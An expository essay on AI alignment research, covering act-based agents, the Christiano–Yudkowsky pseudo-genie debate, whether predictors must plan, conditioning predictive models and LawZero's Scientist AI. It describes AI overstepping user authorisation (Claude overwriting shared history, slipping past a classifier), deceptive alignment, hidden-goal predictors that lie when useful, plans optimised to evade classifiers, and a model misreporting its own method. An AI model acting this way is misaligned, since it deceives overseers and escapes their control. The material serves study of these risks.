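Under counterfactual oversight, a machine only has to predict what its user would say about the next action. It doesn't need a theory of what would be best for the user in fifty years' time. Christiano calls agents of this general type "act-based", because they follow the user's short-term preferences about each action. Suppose a user wants to turn down a dinner invitation:

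- An approval-directed agent sends the reply that the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner sends the reply that the user would tell it to send.
- A narrow value learner sends the reply that the user would prefer it to send, after working out what they want here, perhaps a free evening without hurting anyone's feelings.

The boundary between short-term and long-term preferences isn't sharp. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for their research team and live a fulfilling life. Christiano says it is unclear where on this scale the important differences arise.

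Christiano argues that act-based agents can be wrong about people in many ways and still be safe. Even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough for an agent to guess that the user wouldn't do, approve of or want anything that kills the user. A slightly better but still inaccurate model would lead the agent to ask the user what to do, and not to manipulate them. The user's answers would then correct many of its other mistakes. Christiano pictures the right behaviour at the centre of a massive crater of good-enough behaviours that all eventually lead to the same place, so the builders only have to land somewhere in the crater.

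This argument is good for gross errors but weaker for manipulation, because an agent may know that its user objects to manipulation and still misjudge what counts as manipulation. If it thinks leaving out a plan's drawbacks is ordinary politeness, asking the user what to do won't correct the mistake.

The argument also depends on the quality of the user's answers, because act-based agents have only as much foresight as the user. Christiano therefore wants users, with help from other act-based agents, to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. Users could still take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He offers this as a temporary solution that might last until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today.

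*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 reassessment, explains what could still be valuable about approval-directed agents. An agent that seeks its user's future approval may deceive or brainwash them to get it. If it instead judges each plan by what the user thinks now, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score, because the user hasn't been brainwashed yet. Similarly, someone who admires an honest friend may reject tricking that friend into thinking well of them, because they can imagine the friend's disgust.

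But an AI might consider billions of plans, so it would need a learned substitute for the user, which might differ from the real person. The substitute also can't evaluate plans that the user doesn't understand, and an AI designing new materials would encounter these repeatedly. The reassessment expresses doubt about Christiano's solutions to these two problems and offers no complete solution of its own.

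### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed what happens when the predictions are wrong. Their discussion is in the comments under *Task-directed AGI*, an Arbital article on AI that carries out limited orders, which Bostrom calls a genie. Yudkowsky preferred a cautious genie that takes its orders from real people.

Christiano objected that constantly consulting people would become impractical, especially when they need AI help to give the instructions. If a person needs advice from ten genies to make each decision, and each genie needs a decision from a person before it can advise, three levels of consultation turn one decision into 1,111. He also argued that a genie can't avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky answered that it might be much easier to teach an AI to make a burrito without unnecessary side effects,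 and to report any large effects it expected, than to predict everything people would say about burrito-making.

Christiano's proposal was to convert the genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability, and otherwise acts on the reply it predicts. He made two claims about it:

- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would fail catastrophically too.
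- **Strong claim:** if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the real genie would fail catastrophically too.

The strong claim matters more in practice, because every predictor makes mistakes. Christiano set aside one exception, in which the AI thinks it may be in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person.

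Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that nothing else changes. The person's memory could change, for example. If the pseudo-genie first consults someone on question 100, they won't remember the last 99 questions as they would if they had answered them. He also expected that most genies worth building couldn't reliably make accurate predictions at the most critical moments.

Against the strong claim, Yudkowsky described ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which is reasonable given its evidence but obviously wrong to anyone who can see into the barrel, and the person is appalled. The barrels represent parts of human values that earlier answers don't reveal. Yudkowsky thought such cases were the reason to keep people in the loop.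 Occasional random reviews don't help much, since at Christiano's example rate there is only a one-in-100,000 chance that anyone checks the tenth barrel.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more ordinary version of this problem. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of these actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history.

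Yudkowsky was more worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would make some important remark at least once in every hundred rounds of instructions, and leaving it out of all hundred would be catastrophic. In any single round, the best guess is that the person won't make it. A pseudo-genie that always acts on the likeliest response will therefore never include the remark. If it instead samples a response at random, with a 1% chance of the remark each time, the chance that the remark is missing from all hundred rounds is

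0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. A real person would probably notice by the last few rounds that they hadn't made the remark, and make it. A predictor could copy this by taking the earlier rounds into account, and Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply along these lines. But he pointed out that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million of them. Over that many rounds, sampling would almost certainly produce the remark at some point, though perhaps too late. The likeliest response would never include it.

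The same thing could happen with safety checks. A person with a 40% chance of catching a problem at each of ten independent checks will miss it at all ten only 0.6% of the time. A pseudo-genie that acts on the most likely response will miss it every time. Yudkowsky considered this exact case unlikely, because a person who misses one check will often miss the others too. Sampling avoids the worst of both problems, so how a system uses its predictions can matter as much as how accurate they are.

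The two men also expected different consequences from small faults. Yudkowsky compared building a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle that can explode because one seal is at the wrong temperature. Christiano thought most errors about people would lead to actions that weren't quite what the user wanted, and that such errors would be regrettable but temporary. In his view, a catastrophe requires an intelligent system working towards goals that people don't share.

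### Sampling and searching

Could a system that predicts people acquire such goals? Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano reports it, is that a predictor might learn a general rule, such as "people take and approve the actions that maximise expected utility". The rule would need some definition of utility, which might differ from what people value. The system could then kill its users because that was the best action according to the rule. (Whether accurate prediction requires a machine to plan is a separate question.)

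Christiano doesn't find this objection convincing. He argues that such a system would have made an objectively bad prediction, which people would find comically bad. He thinks it is fairly easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. The dispute is about how hard it would be for the system to notice that its prediction was wrong, or at least uncertain. Christiano acknowledges that this may look easy to us partly because we are humans predicting humans.

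Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the argument worked for a system that samples from the actions people might take, but not for one that searches for the best action. Suppose one of a million possible replies to an email would trick the user into giving it the highest rating. A system that picks a reply at random would choose it one time in a million. One that picks at random from the top 1% by rating would choose it one time in 10,000, and one that always takes the top-rated reply would choose it every time. Carey's objection is therefore much stronger against approval-directed agents, which look for the action with the most approval, than against imitation learners.

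In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky similarly argued that a system might correctly predict that its user would approve a proposal, and the proposal might still kill them, because the system had searched for something extreme that the user would approve by mistake. Christiano thought that a classifier could identify most instructions that a person would strongly object to, as long as the instructions came from predictions of what a person would say. He agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to get past the classifier, but he thought such optimisation "should never ever happen". Builders who rely on his argument therefore have to limit how hard the system searches, which may make it less useful.

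### When the person is wrong

Even perfect predictions would copy the reviewer's mistakes. Christiano calls this approach a "black box" use of human judgment, because it defines the right action only by what people would say or do in suitable conditions. A judgment counts as a mistake if the person would change it after thinking for long enough and hearing an explanation. Counterfactual oversight can correct many such mistakes by giving the reviewer more time and better advice. But like the question-answering design, it would follow any mistake that remained, even if the AI had the information to correct it.

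Christiano's alternative, a "white box" method, would start from the reasons behind a judgment. Suppose a patient refuses a vaccine after misreading the risk of a side effect as one in 100 instead of one in 100,000. A white-box system would trace the refusal to the misreading and conclude that the patient wanted to avoid a serious risk. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano says that such methods seem more promising intuitively. One example is inverse reinforcement learning, which treats people's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, disturbed by noise and error, and tries to recover the goal. (His distinction is related to an earlier one in Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, where a black-box AI uses human philosophers' minds without its builders understanding what philosophy is.)

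But behaviour alone can't show which actions are mistakes. Suppose Ann loses her queen in a chess game. She may want to win and have made a blunder, or she may want to lose and have played well. She may also have no preference about the result and be moving out of habit. With suitable assumptions about how she chooses her moves, all three explanations can fit every game she ever plays. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the problem as

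H(R, p) > H(π)

Here R is what a person wants, p is how they turn wants into actions, π is their resulting behaviour, and H measures uncertainty. The inequality means that wants and decision-making together contain more information than behaviour does, so even perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves something about them unknown. If people also knew exactly how Ann chose her moves, they could deduce what she wanted. To start, they need an assumption that observation can't supply, such as that players who groan after a move regret it.

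Christiano has posed an easier version of the problem, in which someone has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. He thought it was still wide open whether they could find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

Developers can still correct for biases they already know about. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) recommends this for systems trained on human ratings, and treats each rating as a measurement that bias may have distorted. It also warns that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback could be paternalistic. The patient who refused the vaccine might have read the leaflet correctly and still not wanted to be vaccinated.

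## Must a machine that predicts people well also be a planner?

Considered judgment and counterfactual oversight both rely on a good predictor of people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that such a predictor may be as hard to make safe as any other powerful AI. People plan, so a machine that predicts their work well probably has to plan too. A planner here means a system that picks its outputs or its thoughts for their expected consequences. (The people in this debate usually say "consequentialist".)

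Jessica Taylor, then also a researcher at MIRI, discussed the objection with Soares and published a summary. Christiano and another researcher, Daniel Dewey, then debated it with Taylor in the comments, many of which appear in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*.

### Predicting two weeks of work

According to Taylor, Soares argues that a machine could forecast a person's plans by physically simulating their body and brain, but this would take far too much computing power. More plausibly, the machine would work out the person's goal and then use its own planning ability to find a way to achieve it. To be confident in the forecasts, its builders would need some understanding of how that ability works.

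Dewey expected developers to build predictors for a wide variety of systems without first understanding each one, and he didn't see why planners should be an exception. An AI can learn to predict the weather without a hand-made weather faculty, so perhaps it can learn to predict planners without a hand-made planning faculty. He thought a model far simpler than his brain could roughly predict most of what he did.

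Taylor had also asked Soares about computer vision, where neural networks learn to recognise objects without anyone programming the rules. Taylor gave three reasons why vision is easier. Vision doesn't need a long chain of thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. People already do it with something similar to a neural network. And planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than mistaking a cat for a dog.

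Taylor's case centers on predictions that require a long series of thoughts. Suppose a machine must predict how a mathematician will answer a hard question after two weeks of work. The mathematician breaks the question into parts, and the machine may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will predict badly unless it has a huge amount of computing power. Once it predicts well, it must be choosing its thoughts at least as competently as the mathematician, though they needn't be the same thoughts.

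Shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict what the mathematician would say after one minute. Taylor's argument applies to tasks such as new research lasting more than an hour. Weather forecasting may also involve some planning, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region, but Taylor thought primitive planning would be enough for that.

A comment under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives another reason to expect planners. Training on very hard and varied problems will tend to favour a model that plans, because planning works on many more kinds of problem than rules of thumb do.

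### Where Christiano agrees and disagrees

Christiano thought the argument was mostly right. A design that needs only a predictor isn't necessarily simpler to build if the predictor has to forecast intelligent people. Building such a predictor will probably mean building a planner, with the usual dangers. If the builders don't do so deliberately, training will probably produce a planner anyway, and nobody will understand how it works.

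Christiano disagreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about what researchers should do next. They wanted a better theory of planning, including decision theory. He found two reasons for this work unpersuasive. The first is that many decision theories would lead an AI to keep the theory it already has, so an AI that started with the wrong one might never change it. He replied that act-based agents largely avoid this danger because they defer to people, who can correct them later.

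The second reason is that planners might fail in strange ways that nobody has thought of. The idea of blackmail from a distant superintelligence had already surprised researchers. Christiano saw some merit in this reason, but thought that people could make such mistakes about as easily without AI.

He then added a third reason, which he didn't dismiss. If people don't understand how effective planning works, the systems they understand will tend to lose out to systems they don't, which could make alignment much harder.

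Christiano's reply about deference seems to succeed only in part, because a machine that defers to people by predicting their wishes has to predict those wishes correctly, and Soares's objection is about what happens inside the predictor.

Taylor suggested that decision theory might matter directly when a machine predicts someone who is writing a paper on the subject, because the machine may need the right decision theory among the models it can learn. Another commenter replied that for any model with a bad decision theory, a closely related model has a better one and makes better predictions. Training can switch to the better model once some examples distinguish the two.

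This may also take less work than it sounds. If models can differ in 20 yes/no ways, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible models, but only 20 single changes to try on any one of them. The commenter considered a wrong decision theory a mild fault, and thought a system unable to recover from it would have no chance against a malicious one.

By this stage, Taylor and Dewey agreed that a machine could learn to plan without anyone designing or understanding that ability. They had not yet settled whether such a machine's predictions would be safe.

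### A good planner with the wrong goal

Taylor argued that a very accurate predictor would be safe but a somewhat accurate one might not be. A machine could be very good at planning and only mediocre at working out people's goals. It might predict people well in training but afterwards occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal.

Suppose a hospital manager spends two weeks on each plan to shorten the waiting list, and a predictor learns from a hundred of these plans. Every one shortens the list by treating patients sooner. The predictor forecasts them well, but it models the manager as wanting a short list, when the manager actually wants patients to be treated. Then a new rule allows hospitals to remove anyone who doesn't answer a letter within a week. When the hospital asks the predictor what the manager would do now, it produces an expert plan to shorten the list without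 treating anyone, by sending 40,000 letters in the week when most people are on holiday and removing those who don't reply.

The machine's skill at planning makes its mistake about the manager dangerous. A worse planner with the same mistake might have produced a muddle, which the hospital would have thrown away. Nor can the hospital count on a failing question-answerer to produce gibberish, because all the details of this plan work towards the same bad result. Another hundred ordinary plans wouldn't fix the problem either, because the predictor needs examples in which a plan shortens the list without treating patients, or the reverse.

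Taylor also described a more extreme possibility, in which the predictor contains a planner with its own goal. This predictor is sometimes correct, but gives a wrong answer whenever doing so serves that goal. Taylor wasn't completely convinced by the overall argument and was trying to state it in its strongest form.

### Would an imitator do what no human has done?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the safety of machines that learn to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such a disaster needs a very careful argument, and they reply to six arguments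 for it.

Yudkowsky made the argument closest to Soares's objection in a 2008 essay. A good predictor has to decide what to think about, and it does so in order to predict accurately. A planner with that goal might try to take over the world's resources to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner inside the predictor would need a model of what its choices affect. In the simplest model, its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In a much more complicated model, they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Everything the planner has experienced fits the simple model, so it has little reason to take the complicated one seriously. It might discover its influence if a calculation happened to make the hardware malfunction, but engineers work hard to prevent that.

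Ordinary training gives this reply some support because, as with the oracle's forecasts, it treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. At least within one round of training, this rewards planning how to predict but not how to change the world.

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a machine that can simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that a machine can have this ability without using it to act on the world. A planning routine might work out which emails and payments would get a batch of computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made until something sends the emails.

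These replies don't depend much on how accurate the predictor is, but they also don't deal with Taylor's case, in which the hospital's predictor outputs a bad plan and people carry it out. That can happen even if the predictor never escapes and has no model of its own influence.

David Krueger argues that an imitator might learn to "achieve X" rather than "achieve X as a human would", because the first idea is simpler, and then pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter point out that the imitator has to explain all its data, and no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal. They expect an advanced learner to notice the difference between the two ideas.

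This reply depends on high accuracy and on data that reveal the mistake. It is stronger for a predictor that has learned from a vast range of human behaviour, which would include plenty of evidence that hospital managers care about patients, than for one that has seen only a hundred plans, all consistent with the wrong goal.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts out the rest of the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Their reply holds if the imitator copies the limits of human planning as well as human aims. A machine like Taylor's, which plans better than it understands people, might not copy those limits.

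Christiano's own worry, which he considered only possibly correct, is that a predictor might give significant weight to the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. These beings would reproduce human behaviour faithfully, then introduce a few well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from a range of important and exploitable ones, and that a model that picks from the same range without the beings is simpler and explains the data equally well. Their answer depends more on how the predictor measures simplicity than on how accurate it is.

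The last argument is adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A planner inside the imitator might behave well during training so that nobody changes its goal, then pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the original examples involve reinforcement learners, and that an imitator's internal planner has no particular reason to believe that the world continues after the next training step.

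They also argue that training would remove such a planner. Its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, which takes no intelligence. They therefore expect training to replace the planner with something that always approves, or to reuse its circuits for something more useful. They are less sure of this argument because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the same parts both plan and imitate.

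Their main argument depends on accuracy in the situations that matter most, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee. It is still a serious argument because, for an imitator, wiping out humanity would be a far larger error than the hospital's. But it covers only extinction, not smaller disasters, and only imitators. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learners that plan over the long term do pose an existential risk, and they want regulators to restrict them.

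### Planning inside language models

Soares and Dewey argued about machines that didn't yet exist. Researchers can now look for planning inside language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of human text.

In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought, finding a rhyme only when it needed one.

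To check, they used a second, more interpretable network to translate the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was therefore using the final word to choose the words before it.

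The method captures only part of what happens inside the model. In a related experiment on why the model declines some questions, the researchers had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Hidden steps also aren't always plans. When the model works out (4 + 5) × 3, it represents the 9 internally without writing it, but as a step in the calculation rather than a target it is writing towards.

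In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed much simpler tests and applied them to many models. They used steering, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal signals while it ran. This could change the rhyme a model produced, or an answer such as "whale" that it gave to a question. Even a short answer can require some looking ahead. A model has to write "a" before "whale" but "an" before "elephant", so it needs some information about the noun before it writes the article.

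Ma and Rui add a qualification in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They trained a simple probe that could read the coming rhyme from a model's signals at the end of the first line, and the information was clearer in larger models. They then used activation patching, which swaps signals between two runs to see whether the output changes. They found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on the information at that point.

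The two sets of results are compatible. Steering shows that a model will respond to a signal that researchers add, while patching tests whether it relies on the signal it already has. A model might carry information about the rhyme and still choose the word later, using the first line instead. So finding information about a future word inside a model isn't enough to show that the model is planning.

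These experiments support Taylor and Dewey's shared view that a machine can learn to plan ahead without anyone building a planner into it. They are much weaker evidence that prediction *requires* planning, since most of the models Ma and Rui tested could complete couplets without relying on a plan at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been further trained to act as an assistant, so its planning may not come from prediction alone.

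A line of verse is also much shorter than two weeks of research, and a rhyme is a harmless goal that anyone can check. None of these experiments tests whether a model that predicts long human projects might plan well for a goal it has misunderstood. Asking the model may not help, since Claude did sums by one method and described another when asked, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*.

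Researchers could test for Taylor's problem by training a predictor on cases where two goals agree and then testing it on cases where they conflict. Yudkowsky feared that such tests might come too late. In another discussion with Christiano, he said that a simple model might seem to learn a human concept perfectly only because its test problems were just like its training problems. He and Christiano might not find out who was right until a system was already doing something critical.

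## Can a predictor be built that has no goals of its own?

A predictor trained on human text learns from people who had goals, so it may pick up those goals along with their knowledge. Even if it doesn't, it may have to predict what someone with bad goals would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) looked for safe ways to use a language model that only predicts. A later proposal, Scientist AI, changes both the training data and the training process so that the predictor has no preference about the effects of its answers.

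### Asking about a chosen situation

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a machine that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turns events into training text, from people writing to websites publishing to developers collecting and filtering the pages. To predict the text well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it.

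A prompt then serves as evidence about the world. If the model receives the opening of a news report about an earthquake, it has to infer what kind of world would contain that report and continue the report accordingly. This is called conditioning. In principle, people could condition the model on a talented team starting a research project today and ask for the paper the team publishes a year later. To predict the paper, the model would have to work out much of the research.

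Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it began a report that claimed to present a full solution. But people can condition only on what the camera could show, such as a document with an impressive title, and not on the solution being correct.

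A model trained on past text may also not predict the future at all. A version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 inauthentic, though it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It may have treated text from the future as fiction. Developers could attach a genuine date and web address to every training document, which would make it easier to ask for a real forecast.

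### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

A model that has to continue a brilliant piece of research may infer that an AI wrote it, and that AI may be hostile. Chess allows a similar inference, since an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from two people in 1990 but from a machine by 2022. GPT-3.5 once ended an article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any document, and one in 10,000 to people solving alignment within a year. If someone conditions the model on a full solution appearing next year, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it. About 91% of the model's continuations will be predictions of what such an AI would write to manipulate the reader. For a document that people had a one-in-ten chance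 of producing themselves, the figure would be about 1%.

A model can imitate a dangerous AI without having bad goals or being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a human researcher shouldn't be trusted while doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. They also note that the method seems to work only when dangerous AI is unlikely, which is when it is least needed, because the more likely dangerous AI is, the more often the model will imitate it.

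They consider several remedies and find a weakness in each.

| Remedy | Why it might help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a disaster that stops AI development, such as the loss of chip factories | People are likelier to have written whatever comes later | A hostile AI that already exists could fake the evidence |
| Train only on older text | Powerful AI was less likely to exist then | The model has less to learn from |
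| Condition on developers choosing a safer way to build AI | Any AI author is likelier to be benign | Someone has to know which way is safer |
| Split the work into many modest requests | Each request is plausible for a human author | Every request is another chance to get a hostile author |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn never to predict an AI | The filter must catch everything, and an AI could get people to write for it |
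| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | Harmful text may not pass the check | Few useful answers take this form |
| Ask for less | A human author remains the likeliest | The most valuable work is out of reach |

The first five remedies extend the range of safe requests, at best to what some conceivable group of people could produce. A request for anything beyond that gives the model strong grounds to infer that the author is an AI.

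Hubinger and colleagues would also like a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions, which would rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. They call this "consequence-blindness" but doubt that anyone can define it fully. A prediction can affect the world through its readers, other AIs that anticipate it, and the questions people ask next. They don't know whether realistic training would favour a predictor that ignores all these effects, or how to encourage one.

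### Keeping claims apart from facts

Scientist AI is the project of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the misbehaviour of current systems to two stages of their training. The systems first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for the effects of their actions, including the effect on human raters. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They want to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

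*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The design's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word.

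Before training, a program sorts every record into one of two kinds, a step Bengio and colleagues call "epistemic contextualization". It classifies direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as "communication acts", which are records of who said what, where and when. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to use all the evidence to infer whether the product is safe.

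Suppose 70% of such products are safe. Makers call their product safe 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it isn't. A system that imitates makers will call a product safe 90.5% of the time. But the probability that a product is safe, given that its maker says so, is

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73

so the maker's word has raised it by only about three percentage points.

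This is a small case of a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after someone has started with a prior opinion and taken account of the evidence. The Predictor's training target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ is a broad prior that favours short causal explanations. Training reduces an error score, J, that reaches zero only when every answer matches this posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

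The Predictor must also learn about facts that nobody recorded directly. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other unobserved statements that might matter. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the final answer can average over several explanations.

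Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor real facts over distorted readings because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is poisonous, that explains hospital admissions, laboratory results and warnings in several languages. A distorted reading of "poisonous" would be hard to fit to all of them. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what somebody said.

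The design partly avoids the hazard of imitating a dangerous author. The Predictor estimates whether a research plan will work instead of continuing the plan in its author's voice, and evidence that a hostile AI wrote the plan should count against it. But someone still has to write the plan, and if an ordinary language model does, the same hazard applies, with the Predictor as a check on it.

### Training that ignores consequences

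Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rule is meant to remove the incentive that could lead an oracle to forecast a bank run and so cause it.

This rules out reinforcement learning from results in the world and keeping whichever version forecasts best after release, the kind of selection Hudson warned about. Developers have to choose between versions by how well each fits the fixed data. They may add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

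The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats the release of an answer as a change made from outside and works out what would follow. It scores higher for forecasting those effects accurately, but not for causing them.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Imagine exchanging futures that the prior treats as equally likely while leaving the past alone. Call this exchange σ. Training is consequence-invariant if

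ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

for every such exchange. Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps of training, σQₜ is the same Predictor with the futures exchanged, and ν is the probability of that training step. Training therefore can't prefer a Predictor that brings about one future to its twin that brings about the other.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range will be accurate once published, so a Predictor with a goal could steer the marker by choosing among them. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the marker right at position 3 must push it left just as hard at position −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5 from every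 starting point, because that would require pushing right at both positions.

It could still steer the marker to zero, because that goal is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on a goal having equally likely alternatives, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often real goals have them. They prove that the ideal posterior has the symmetry, but they require it only of the training process, since a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors. They also concede that the property is hard to test from outside. The symmetry property partly supplies the definition that Hubinger and colleagues doubted anyone could give, but it does not answer their question about realistic training.

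### A guardrail made from the same Predictor

An indifferent Predictor would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor. So before the surrounding software, called the scaffold, releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some harm, H, that the designers have named:

Δ = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, and logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The scaffold sets a negative result to zero. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction".

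In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, Δ is about 3.7. A cautious designer would set the threshold far below that.

The rule depends on silence being the safe choice, which it may not be for a doctor handling an emergency. It also protects only against harms the designers thought to name. The Predictor can forecast whether an action would break a moral principle, but as LawZero says, it doesn't care about the principle.

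### The safety theorem

A Predictor that underestimated harm would let its own dangerous answers through the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce one:

1. The designers choose a harm and a limit on how much the whole deployment may raise its log-odds, compared with withholding every answer. A Predictor is dangerous if it exceeds this limit with the guardrail on, as judged by the ideal posterior.
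2. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their error score, J.
3. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
4. They assume that training multiplies the dangerous share of any band by at most C.

It follows that, at every stage of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The dangerous share is at most C × R in each band, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

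Nobody can calculate R or C directly yet, so the theorem is only as convincing as the reasons for thinking their product is small.

### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that need many errors, or very large ones. They give the example of a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make them all is

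0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

But the errors might not be independent. Suppose a Predictor has wrongly learned that lonely people get better the more they talk to a chatbot. That one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of Predictors that make it could be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they learn to new cases, so we should expect them to apply their mistakes to new cases too.

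The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. A more detailed bound in their appendix shows what matters instead. Within a band, the dangerous share during training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

- K measures how well the information that guides training happens to pick out dangerous Predictors.
- K₀ measures how far the random starting point favours them.
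- N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm.
- d is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ.
- Ψ measures how unlikely it is, per dimension, that errors line up in a harmful pattern.

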